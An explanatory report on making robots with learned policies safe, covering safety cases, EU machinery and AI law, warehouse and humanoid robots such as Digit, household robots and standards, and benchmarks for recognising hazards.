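A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for every step. For a camera that stops a robot, the main claim might be that the robot will stop before anyone in a particular warehouse can reach it. Supporting claims would cover the lighting, the clothes and postures in the training data, the test results for each, and the checks that detect a dirty lens.

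A safety case suits learned components because it can combine many kinds of evidence. It also requires the engineer to write down the conditions under which the argument holds. If one condition is that everyone wears a reflective vest, the warehouse manager knows that visitors need vests. After retraining, the team can check which claims in the argument need new evidence.

The weakness of a safety case is that the company that wants to sell the robot usually writes it. A long document can hide a missing piece of evidence, and 65,000 hours of data can't support a claim that needs 3 million, however they are presented. Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent reviewer who looks for reasons the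 claim might be false reduces this risk.

### A second channel without learning

Engineers can also pair the learned component with a conventional one. If a camera system that uses a neural network and a certified laser scanner can each stop the robot independently, the scanner may still detect a person the camera misses. The scanner keeps its performance level whatever the camera does, so engineers can rely on its protection without certifying the network. The camera can add protection that the scanner lacks.

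The argument is sound as long as the camera can only add stops. But factories often want a camera so that the robot doesn't stop for every cardboard box. Suppose 18 boxes and 2 people enter the scanner's field every hour. A camera that cancels the stop for boxes would prevent 18 stops an hour. But if it mistakes 1 person in 10,000 for a box, it will cancel a necessary stop once every 5,000 hours, a rate 200 times the PL d limit. The scanner no longer protects a person whom the camera mistakes for a box, so the network needs the evidence that the second channel was supposed to make unnecessary.

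Two channels can also fail together. A tall shelf may hide someone from both the camera and the scanner, and dust may affect both. If each misses 1 approach in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same approach once in a million. If 5% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the scanner miss, both will miss the same approach about 50 times in a million.

### Statistical tests of policies

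Researchers usually test a learned policy by running it many times and counting failures. They don't need to know how the network works, and the test covers the whole robot instead of one part. A practical amount of testing can also support modest claims. After 300 independent trials without a dangerous event, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of such an event is 1% per trial. Ten robots running day and night can collect 3,000 hours in less than two weeks, which is enough to support a rate below one dangerous event per 1,000 hours if none occurs.

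A rate like that is far too high for a safety function, but it can be useful for a policy that a certified monitor supervises. The test can show how often the monitor has to act, and the monitor's certificate covers how reliably it does so.

The main objection is that the result holds only for situations like those in the test. Robot tasks are also long, and Li and colleagues warn that errors compound from step to step. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, then over 500 steps it has a 39% chance of making at least one. A short test of single movements would make the policy look much better than it is. Standardised evaluation is also an open problem, according to Li and colleagues, so two manufacturers can report success rates from tests of very different difficulty.

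### What EU law will require from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the 2006 machinery directive on January 20, 2027, and treats learned safety components more strictly than conventional ones. The maker of an ordinary person-detecting device, such as a laser scanner, can assess its own device if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The maker of a safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. Draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm this requirement.

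If a manufacturer builds the learned safety system into a machine instead of selling it separately, the notified body has to assess only that system. The regulation reserves this stricter assessment for products that have a serious potential risk and another problem, such as missing standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. An EU preparatory document, available from the Austrian Parliament, had already raised the concern that manufacturers might be unable to fully assess machine learning before sale.

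The regulation's safety requirements include the following:

- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct such a machine at all times.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- Software-based safety systems in a self-evolving machine must be able to record data about their decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
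- The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.

A conventional safety controller with fixed zones could enforce the limits on movement but not the limits on the task, because a robot can do the wrong job without leaving its zone. None of these requirements sets a failure rate or a number of test hours, so the notified body has to judge how much evidence is enough.

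The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers systems whose parameters stay fixed in use, as most learned systems' do (Intertek, 2025). *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, by the testing company Intertek, argues that a pre-trained model may still count if it adapts its behaviour during operation. This interpretation isn't law, and Intertek could gain work from it. The European Commission's guide may settle the question, but IBF Solutions reports that only draft chapters are available and that their content may change.

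For a camera system with fixed parameters, it may make little practical difference at first whether the system counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, its maker can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, notes that no harmonised machinery standards on AI are available yet, although the requirements still apply.

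Updates are another difficulty. The law treats a change after sale as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A retrained network that the manufacturer had planned to release would not meet this definition, even though its test hours would have to be counted again from zero.

### How the AI Act fits in

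The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally applied its rules for high-risk AI directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, changed this to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale. These requirements must apply by August 2, 2028.

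For about 18 months, makers of learned safety components will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements but not the AI Act's additional ones. Until specific machinery standards exist, manufacturers can use any harmonised standards published under the AI Act to show that they meet the new machinery requirements.

The 2026 regulation also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The term covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as well as components whose failure endangers them. According to an explanatory passage, a system intended solely for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. A learned policy that moves a robot arm is intended for automation, but its failure could injure someone, so it might fall under the second part of the definition.

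Even then, an AI component counts as high-risk under these rules only if the product that contains it also requires assessment by an outside body. Industrial robots as such are not on the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need such an assessment. A learned policy on an industrial arm would therefore probably not count as high-risk if a conventional safety system protects people from it.

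## Do the methods work in warehouses?

A warehouse robot moves around, so a fence around one machine can't enclose every place where it might hit someone. By 2010, Kiva Systems was keeping people off a whole area of floor, while the makers of driverless trucks let people walk in the same aisles and fitted the trucks with bumpers and laser scanners. Both methods still work when a learned policy moves the robot, as long as the robot can stop safely. A two-legged robot may not be able to, because it can fall over when its motors lose power.

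### Kiva's closed floor

Kiva's robots were low and wheeled. Each one drove under a set of shelves, lifted it and carried it to a worker at the edge of the floor, who took out the items a customer had ordered. The robots read coded stickers on the floor to find their position, and a central computer planned their routes to avoid collisions. The smaller model could carry about 450 kg at 1.3 m per second. At that speed the load alone has 380 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 50 times as much as DLR's light arm had in the crash tests at 2 m per second.

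The robots did not have to recognise people, because people normally stayed off the floor. But workers had to go in to pick up a fallen item or remove a broken robot. At first they marked the squares where they would be working, and the traffic software sent the robots around those squares. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 and later gave these workers a vest with a transmitter. The robots could detect the vest from a distance and change their routes without anyone marking squares.

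Rerouting keeps the warehouse running, but its protection is only as reliable as the traffic software. A safer procedure works like the gate of a fenced cell. A worker asks to enter, a safety-rated circuit stops the robots in that part of the floor, and the gate unlocks only after they have stopped. Each worker takes a key from the gate, and the robots cannot restart until everyone has returned their keys and someone outside has pressed a reset button.

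The two methods also respond differently to faults. A broken wire in the gate circuit stops the robots, but a vest with a flat battery sends no signal, so the robots keep following their routes. A vest is therefore a useful second layer of protection, but it shouldn't be the only one unless something checks that it works before the worker goes in.

### Trucks among people

Driverless trucks have carried loads along factory aisles since the 1950s. The early ones followed a wire, and for decades their main protection was a soft bumper with a switch inside. When the bumper touched someone, the switch triggered the brakes. The truck had to stop before the bumper was fully compressed, so it had to move slowly. A truck that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s, but 2 m to stop from 2 m/s, and a truck with a two-metre bumper would be too long to turn many corners.

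A laser scanner does the same job without contact, and its protective field can be as long as the truck's stopping distance. The truck switches to a longer field as it speeds up and to a differently shaped one in a bend. Besides the usual leg-sized cylinder, testers place a 200 mm cylinder on the floor to represent someone lying down. ISO 3691-4, the current standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires the system that detects people to meet PL d. It also requires half a metre of clearance beside the truck's path, so that the truck can't pin a passer-by against a rack.

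A truck's protective field normally covers only its stopping distance. Unlike the separation formula for robot arms, it doesn't allow for a person walking towards the machine, so the truck can still hit someone who steps out of a side aisle just in front of it. Warehouses reduce this risk with marked walkways and lower speeds at crossings.

A learned policy could steer the truck, and the scanner would still stop it.

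### Collisions and strain

Deaths from mobile robots appear to be rare. At most seven of the 41 American deaths in Layne's count involved them, but the count ends in 2017, before the largest warehouse fleets existed.

Far more warehouse workers hurt themselves by lifting, reaching and twisting. Reveal, an American investigative news organisation, obtained internal records from 150 Amazon warehouses for *How Amazon Hid Its Safety Crisis* (2020). Between 2016 and 2019, the rate of serious injuries was about 50% higher in warehouses with robots than in those without. Reveal attributed this to the pace of work. Workers who had walked between shelves, picking about 100 items an hour, now stood still while robots brought the shelves to them. Some had to pick as many as 400 items an hour, with no walking in between to rest their arms and backs.

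Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries than conventional ones but 77% more of the less severe kind. This fits the idea that robots remove some heavy and hazardous work and make the remaining work more repetitive. These results may differ from Reveal's partly because Reveal counted any injury that led to time off or lighter duties.

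Both comparisons cover all injuries in a building, so they don't measure how often robots hit people. But they show that a warehouse can keep people and robots perfectly separate and still injure more workers than before. The employer sets how many items a person picks per hour, and a safety controller doesn't limit that number.

### What learned policies do now

In 2025 Amazon presented Vulcan, an arm with touch sensors that stows and picks items in crowded shelf compartments, and DeepFleet, a learned model that coordinates the traffic of its mobile robots. By November 2025 Agility's Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs in Flowery Branch, Georgia, according to *'Hardest-working' humanoid robot hits milestone after moving 100,000 warehouse totes* (Lam, 2025). Another Digit loads machine parts into an industrial washer at a Schaeffler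 factory in South Carolina, as *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports.

Digit's movement is partly learned. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a model, developed using simulation, that coordinates the robot's whole body. The table shows where each type of robot uses learning and what mainly protects people from that robot.

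| Robot | Learned part | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed picking arm | Choosing and carrying out a grasp | Fence or light curtain around the arm |
| Shelf-carrying robots | Traffic planning | Floor closed to people |
| Digit 4 | Whole-body movement | Physical barriers |
| Digit 5 | Whole-body movement and detecting people | Distance, with a stop or a seated posture |

In the first three rows, a mistake by the learned component can damage goods or stop production, but protecting people does not depend on that component. In Digit 5, a learned component helps decide when a person needs protection.

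### When cutting the power causes the accident

When a robot arm bolted to the floor loses power, its brakes hold the joints and it stays where it is. A walking robot has to keep shifting its weight to stay balanced. If the power fails in the middle of a step, it falls, even if brakes lock its joints.

Digit 5 weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). Suppose that its centre of mass is halfway up, at 0.9 m, and ends 0.15 m above the floor. The energy of the fall is then

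mass × gravity × drop = 129 × 9.81 × 0.75 ≈ 950 joules.

| Case | Mass | Speed or drop | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light arm at the 2006 speed limit | 4 kg | 0.25 m/s | 0.125 J |
| Heavy arm at the same limit | 67 kg | 0.25 m/s | 2.1 J |
| Light arm in the crash tests | 4 kg | 2 m/s | 8 J |
| Digit 5 falling over | 129 kg | 0.75 m | 950 J |

The arm masses are reflected masses from the crash tests. The fall has about 7,600 times the energy of the light arm at the speed limit and about 450 times that of the heavy arm. A full load of 22.7 kg, held at the same height, would add 170 joules.

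A person would not absorb all of that energy. In a rough model, the robot is a rigid pole that starts to topple from a lean of 5°. After about 0.9 seconds, its top would hit someone standing 0.9 m away, at a height of 1.6 m and a speed of 2.6 m per second. The reflected mass at the top of the pole is a third of the total, or 43 kg. The earlier formula for a free head gives a force of about 1,600 N on the upper jaw, which breaks at 660 N. The robot could then land on the person and clamp them against the floor.

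A real robot would probably fold at the knees and waist, so it would land closer to its feet and might miss someone 0.9 m away. It may also be able to soften the fall. New Equipment Digest's *Digit*, a product listing for an earlier model, says that model could slow its fall with its arms. That works only if the arms still have power and nobody is underneath them.

### Digit 4 behind barriers

On a fixed arm, cutting the power is the standard safe response to a lost signal. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how a lost signal created a hazard for its robot Digit. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop, and the company then added a safety controller outside the robot. When Digit lost contact with that controller, it fell, a hazard the designers had not accounted for.

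The next design put the safety controller inside the robot, where it could intervene if the main control software had a bug or made a bad decision. Agility also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller provides safety functions at PL d.

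A PL d rating for the controller does not automatically cover the whole stop. In an arm, the brakes and the circuit that cuts the power complete the stop, and engineers can rate both. A walking robot also has to stay balanced while it slows down. If the learned movement model keeps it balanced, the stop depends on the component that the safety controller was supposed to supervise. A flat battery or a broken leg motor can also make the robot fall without any command to stop.

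Agility concluded that these measures weren't enough to guarantee people's safety, and kept every Digit in the field behind barriers whenever its movement or balance posed a risk. In a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal reprinted, Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, the 150 enclosures would cover about 2,800 m².

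### Digit 5 without barriers

Agility Robotics announced Digit 5 on September 15, 2026, for what it calls cooperative safety, which it defines as working in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without barriers. This definition is closer to speed and separation monitoring than to the force-limited arms that work shoulder to shoulder with people, though the term can suggest the latter. The definition does not imply that contact with the robot is harmless.

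According to the company's release, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), the robot continuously monitors for people using AI algorithms and several kinds of sensor. It can respond by moving out of the way, stopping or sitting down. The detection software runs on IGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer inside the robot. Lights and sounds also warn people when the robot is about to move.

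Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the robot's response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In the promotional video Tangermann describes, the robot drops down when someone comes round a corner. If sitting lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.45 m, the energy of a later fall drops from about 950 to 380 joules. A seated robot can also rest on a wide base without power, so sitting gives it something like the safe state that a robot arm already has.

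In McKinsey's interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says the robot should first recognise that it is facing a human, "not a stone pillar", and then "power off parts of it". Switching off the arms would remove one hazard, but the legs must stay powered to keep the robot upright until it is seated.

According to 智东西, Agility says that a separate safety controller inside the robot starts a graded series of protective responses as soon as someone enters a danger zone. This separation protects against errors in the software that plans the work. It doesn't help if the detector misses the person, because nothing then triggers the controller. Agility's earlier Digit robots worked behind barriers, so their hours of operation are little evidence of how often the detector will miss someone.

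Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a partnership with FORT Robotics, which makes safety equipment for machines. The partnership includes a portable pendant for stopping a robot and systems that give the robot information its own sensors can't provide. For example, a sensor at a blind corner could detect someone before the robot's cameras can. But the signal travels over a link that may fail, and the robot must respond to a lost signal by sitting down under control rather than cutting its power, as the early Digit did.

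No customer has yet used Digit 5 long enough to test these claims. In August 2026, Ticong reported that the first units would reach customers that December, but *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) gives mid-2027 for early access and late 2027 for wider availability.

### What outsiders have certified

In 2025 an earlier version of Digit passed a field evaluation at a customer's warehouse by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, a private laboratory that OSHA has approved to test products. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* says these evaluations cover mechanical hazards, electric shock and how people interact with the equipment. The company says the result proves that Digit is ready for real-world work, but it also acknowledges that these evaluations apply to one site. The approval doesn't cover another warehouse, let alone a new model without barriers.

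NVIDIA has an inspection laboratory for AI systems in robots, part of a safety programme called Halos. Agility uses other parts of Halos in its system for detecting people. Controls, Drives & Automation reports that the American accreditation body ANAB has confirmed the laboratory's competence and impartiality. This accreditation means that the laboratory is fit to carry out inspections, but it doesn't show that Digit 5 has passed one. NVIDIA also supplies the robot's safety computer, so an additional inspection by a laboratory with no stake in the hardware would be more convincing.

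Agility plans to expand into Europe from early 2027. Under the Machinery Regulation, if Digit 5's person detection counts as a safety system with self-evolving behaviour, a notified body will have to assess it before sale.

### The missing standard

No published ISO standard covers a robot like Digit. A notice from MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, sets out the gap:

- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that must actively balance.
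- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot that moves about.
- ISO 13482 covers service robots but not robots in industrial workplaces.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO describes its subject as industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The number of legs or wheels doesn't matter, so the standard will also apply to four-legged robots and robots that balance on two wheels. It covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It doesn't cover robots that a person drives by remote control, or loads such as acid or molten metal.

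By June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, and ISO had begun consulting its committee members on it. The next version needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and a final vote follows (ISO, 2026). *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, which takes part in the work, says the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That suggests publication around mid-2028, some months after Agility intends to sell Digit 5 widely. A second part, on installing these robots in a workplace, will come separately.

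ISO standards are voluntary, and a company can carry out its own risk assessment without them. Universal Robots sold its first arm for use without a fence in 2008, eight years before ISO published contact limits for the human body. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that companies will not be able to deploy humanoids safely alongside people until humanoid standards are finished. But without standards, a company has to decide for itself what counts as safe enough, and customers have no common test for comparing robots.

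Falls are the clearest example. The study group called for measurable standards of stability and for tests of how a robot responds to a fall. Suppose 100 robots each work 20 hours a day and fall once every 1,000 hours, which makes two falls a day across the fleet. If someone is within reach of a standing robot 1% of the time, a robot would fall near a person about every 50 days. At one fall every 100,000 hours, this would happen about once in 14 years. A buyer needs to know which fall rate is closer to the real one.

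### Which limits still hold on two legs?

Separation transfers best to warehouses, but the distances are much longer. Suppose Digit 5 needs 0.3 s to detect someone and 1.5 s to sit down. A person walking at 1.6 m per second covers 2.9 m in that time. Adding the robot's height, so that it can't fall on them before it is seated, brings the distance to 4.7 m. A circle of that radius covers 69 m², nearly four times the area of the enclosure that Diez wanted to avoid. Unlike the enclosure, the circle is open to people, but the robot has to sit down whenever someone enters it, so it might get little work done in a busy aisle.

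The robot also has to be able to detect people from that distance. At a blind corner it may first detect a person 2 m away, too late to sit down before they arrive. The warehouse then needs sensors at the corner, a one-way route for people, or a rule that the robot may not stand there.

Speed limits still make the robot's arms and walking less dangerous and give people more time to move away. They do almost nothing about falls, because a robot that topples from a standstill lands about as hard as one that was walking slowly. Force limits have the same weakness. Engineers could keep the robot's hands within the contact limits in ISO 10218-2 while it stands at a bench, but limiting joint torque doesn't reduce the weight of a 129 kg robot that falls on someone's chest.

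A certified stop works for a legged robot only if the certificate covers the whole movement into a stable posture. The certificate must show that the robot stores enough energy to sit down after a power failure and can keep its balance while doing so from any step it might be taking. A simple, separately tested program for sitting down would be easier to assess than the learned model that normally moves the robot. A mechanical failure in a leg could still cause a fall, so people would have to stay out of reach until the robot was seated.

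A wheeled base avoids most of this on a flat warehouse floor. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable and pose a bigger safety risk near people than similar wheeled machines. A wide, heavy base stays upright when the power goes off, so a wheeled robot with a humanoid's arms and learned policy could use the scanner and brakes of a driverless truck. It would need more floor space and could not climb stairs, but few warehouse aisles have stairs.

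## Do the methods work in homes?

A warehouse manager can train the workers, mark walkways and keep children out. A family can do little of this, so a household robot has to be safe around whoever is there. The robot vacuums of the 2000s were safe because they were too small and weak to do much harm. A robot that can carry laundry or help someone out of a chair needs far more strength. Limits on speed and force still make such a robot safer, but engineers set the usual limits with healthy adults and known tasks in mind. These limits also don't prevent harm that takes little speed or force, such as when a robot gently puts down a knife where a toddler can reach it.

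### The Roomba and the PR2

The 2002 Roomba weighed roughly 3 kg, stood less than 10 cm tall and moved at about 0.3 m per second. Its kinetic energy was about 0.14 joules, close to that of DLR's light arm at the 2006 speed limit. It found furniture and feet by touching them with a sprung bumper, detected stair edges with infrared sensors underneath, and switched off its motors when someone lifted it, all without having to recognise a person.

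The robot's low height also helped, because it could hit a standing adult only around the ankles. But in 2015 a robot vacuum in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. The machine was moving at its usual slow speed, but her head was level with its brushes.

Willow Garage, a Californian company, released the PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, in 2010. It grew out of the PR1, which Keenan Wyrobek and Eric Berger developed as students at Stanford, according to Salisbury Lab's *Personal Robotics*. Wyrobek, Berger and colleagues wrote in *Towards a personal robotics development platform* (2008) that the hardest problem for personal robots was making them strong enough for useful work while keeping people safe. Each PR1 arm could carry 5 kg, and its joints were backdrivable, meaning a person could push the arm aside against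 its motors.

Much of the effort of holding out an arm goes into supporting the arm's own weight. Stanford Engineering explains that the designers used springs to carry this weight, as in a garage door, so that the motors could be weak.

For example, a 10 kg arm held out horizontally might have its centre of mass 0.4 m from the shoulder and a 2 kg load in its hand, 0.8 m from the shoulder. Holding up the arm takes a torque of 39 newton-metres and holding the load takes another 16, so without springs the shoulder motor must supply 55. If a fault drove that motor downwards at full torque with the hand empty, the arm's weight would add to the push, and the hand would press down with about 118 N. If springs carried the arm's weight, a motor of 16 newton-metres would be enough, and the same fault would make the hand press down with only about 20 N.

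The springs also work without electricity. According to Wevolver's *PR2*, the arms float when the power is off, so they don't fall on anyone during a power cut.

The rest of the PR2 could do more harm. The robot weighed roughly 200 kg, so it had about 100 joules of kinetic energy when moving at 1 m per second. Willow Garage also gave eleven of the robots to research institutions, where they were used by experts rather than families. The safety chapter of the company's *PR2 User Manual* (2012) includes rules for using the robot.

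### ISO 13482 and its revision

ISO published ISO 13482, the first safety standard for personal care robots, in February 2014 after five years of development, according to euRobotics' *ISO Standardisation Newsletter* (2015). Until then, manufacturers faced uncertainty and a relatively high residual risk (Jacobs and Virk, 2014).

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) covers robots that fetch and carry, robots that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It excludes toys and medical devices. The intended users can be of any age or capability, and where appropriate the standard also protects pets and property.

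It mainly requires the manufacturer to do a risk assessment that covers wrong decisions by the robot, differences in users' knowledge and physical condition, uncertainty about the objects the robot will handle, and people or animals that jump in front of it from the side or from above. euRobotics' *ISO standardisation newsletter* (2017) calls the clauses on incorrect autonomous decisions unique in machinery safety.

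The protective measures resemble those in factories. The standard sets requirements for stopping, speed, force, stability and sensors, and it takes its approach to reliability from ISO 13849. It also defines two zones. When someone enters the first, the robot must slow down, change course or limit its force, and when someone enters the second, it must stop. Both zones can change shape and move with the robot.

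The standard has few numbers for contact with people. In 2014, ISO acknowledged that there was no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts, and suggested that later editions might include figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. A footnote warns designers to check whether the approach speeds in ISO 13855 suit elderly people and children. Each manufacturer therefore has to justify its own limits. According to ISO, a companion report on test methods also lets the manufacturer choose the tests and their settings from its own risk assessment.

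The revision, ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), widens the scope to cover commercial service robots as well as personal ones. It adds cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts, but drops robots that carry people. It also excludes cleaning robots that have their own standards, so it may not cover a robot vacuum. A binding annex sets performance requirements for safety functions. The final draft reached the formal approval stage on July 24, 2025, and ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026. Intertek's webinar notice *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to an updated "EN ISO 13482:2026".

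Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks the revision leaves the main problem unsolved. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that a robot changes what people do, and their reactions then change what the robot does. For example, someone might step back from an approaching robot and trip over a rug, even though the robot never came close. Lee objects that the standard recognises such hazards but sets no binding criteria or test methods for them. Lee also says that older people, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the working groups.

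Both objections are reasonable, though they don't apply to the whole document. The binding annex can still make a stop or a speed limit more reliable, even if nobody has a test for how an 85-year-old will react to the robot. Lee also faults the standard for lacking enforcement mechanisms, but enforcement is a job for governments.

### Which factory assumptions fail

The methods of the 2000s relied on conditions that the factory's owner could control.

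| Assumption in a factory | Situation in a home |
|---|---|
| Trained adults | Children, visitors, pets and people with dementia |
| A fixed layout | Chairs, toys and doors move every day |
| A known task and tool | The owner asks for new chores, and the robot picks up whatever it needs |
| A risk assessment for each installation | The maker assesses one product for thousands of homes |
| Someone who maintains the safety settings | Often nobody |

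OSHA advises assessing each robot in a plant separately, even when the robots are identical, but no engineer will assess every buyer's home. The maker therefore has to set limits that are safe in a difficult home, with a narrow hallway, a steep staircase and a child. In a large, empty flat, those limits make the robot slower than safety requires.

Maintenance can be partly automatic. SafeMove tested the robot's brakes, and a household robot could check its brakes and cameras every night and stop operating if a brake slips or a camera is dirty. But it can't easily detect that someone has moved a stair gate it relies on or hung a heavy bag on its arm.

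Lee argues that makers can't solve the problem by narrowing the conditions of use, because a robot that is safe only in standard rooms with healthy adults is not really a domestic humanoid. The Roomba shows that a robot with one narrow task can still be worth buying. A maker could likewise sell a stronger robot that folds laundry and never enters the kitchen. This robot would be less useful than the advertised ones, but its maker could list its hazards.

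### A toddler on the floor

A toddler may crawl below the plane that a laser scanner covers, so the robot needs cameras or sensors near the floor. A trained worker keeps away from a moving machine, but a toddler may follow it around. If the robot stops whenever the child is within reach, it may stand still for most of the afternoon.

Standing still is not always safe either. If a 30 kg humanoid has its whole weight on one foot, and that foot is on a child's hand, a protective stop would keep the foot there, pressing with 294 N. That is more than twice the clamping limit of 140 N for the back of an adult's hand.

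The adult limits are also wrong for children, whose bones and skin differ from adults' and whose heads are at the height of a robot's knees. A maker could set lower limits, but the pain studies provide no data on children.

Fencing, an old method, works better here. A stair gate across the kitchen door is a fence, and a switch on the gate could stop the robot when someone opens it, as in a factory cell. The protection would depend on the parents closing the gate, which the robot could check with the same switch, rather than on the learned policy or on recognising the child.

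### Helping a frail person to stand

In a factory, the safe response to unexpected force is to stop or let go. If a robot lets go of someone who is halfway out of a chair, the person falls. If it freezes, the person may have to hold a position they are too weak to hold. To reach a safe state, the robot has to lower the person back into the chair, which requires enough power and working joints.

The contact limits also conflict with the task. If a 60 kg person puts 30% of their weight on the robot, it must support 177 N. That is above the clamping limit of 140 N for an adult's breastbone, so the robot could not support them through a single contact with the chest. It would have to spread the load over several places. A frail person may also bruise or break a bone at forces that a healthy adult tolerates.

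A light robot is safer to bump into than a heavy one, but it is easier to pull over when someone leans on it. Suppose a 30 kg humanoid stands with its toes 12 cm in front of its centre of mass. A steady forward pull of about 35 N at a height of 1 m, roughly the weight of a 3.6 kg bag, would tip it unless it leaned back or took a step. Someone who grabs its hand to avoid falling could easily pull harder than that and bring the robot down on top of them.

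A heavy, wide base with a handle would be a better design for this job. ISO 13482 already covers powered walking aids that a person can hold and release freely, which gives the user more control.

### Carrying boiling water

If a robot is carrying a pot of boiling water, a protective stop can cause a spill. When the pot slows down, the water rises towards the front by

rise = half the pot's width × deceleration / gravity

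When a robot carrying a pot of water 20 cm wide brakes at 5 m per second squared, the water rises by about 5 cm at the front, and sloshing can take it higher. Braking at 1 m per second squared raises it by only 1 cm, but a robot moving at 1 m per second then needs 50 cm to stop instead of 10 cm, and 1 s instead of 0.2 s. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m per second covers another 1.3 m in the extra 0.8 s. Braking more gently to avoid a spill therefore adds about 1.7 m to the protective distance.

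The safety controller can't apply this longer distance unless it has information about the load. A weight sensor in the wrist can detect that a pot is heavy but not that the water in it is hot. A temperature sensor in the hand might detect the heat, and a locking lid would make the problem much smaller. The designer could also have the robot bring the cup to the kettle instead of moving the kettle, or forbid the task. When 1X launched its household humanoid NEO in 2025, it said the robot would not handle hot, heavy or sharp things.

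### Harm without a dangerous movement

In the knife example, the robot may move at 5 cm per second, touch nobody and set the blade down gently. The injury happens ten minutes later, when the robot is in another room. A monitor that measures speed, force and distance would not detect the danger, and a protective stop would come too late. The same applies if a robot puts bleach in a drinking bottle, gives someone the wrong pills or leaves a cloth on a hot stove. These are hazards of meaning, because the danger depends on what the objects are and who will use them.

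*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety. Recent work covers avoiding collisions, flexible mechanisms, and coping with faults and falls, but it does little to prevent injuries from a knife the robot is holding.

Small error rates add up quickly in a home. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most would be harmless, such as a badly folded towel. But if only one mistake in 1,000 left something dangerous within reach, a household would face that hazard every ten days on average.

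A designer could give the robot a simple rule, such as to put sharp objects only in a locked drawer, whoever is at home. The family could also remove the hazard by locking the knives away, which is the approach preferred in factory risk assessments. These measures cover only the dangers someone has thought of, so the robot also needs a model that can recognise dangers nobody listed.

### Testing for common sense

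Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark in March 2025 to test whether models recognise such dangers. Its questions draw on science fiction, images of everyday scenes and hospital injury reports. The model judges whether an action is desirable, and the researchers compare its answer with people's judgement. The highest agreement was 84.3%, from a model that followed a "constitution", a list of rules the researchers generated with AI.

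A second version followed in September 2025. In one part, the model watches videos of a safe situation becoming dangerous and has to pick the last moment when someone could prevent the injury. Another part tests whether the model respects the limits of a particular robot, such as its maximum load. In April 2026 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was better than Gemini 3.0 Flash at recognising risks based on injury reports, by 6% in text and 10% in video.

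A model that scores 84.3% disagrees with people on about one question in six. A household robot would do better on an ordinary day, because most chores are easier to judge than the benchmark's questions. But the average counts all mistakes equally, so a model that wrongly forbids ten harmless actions scores worse than one that allows a single fatal action.

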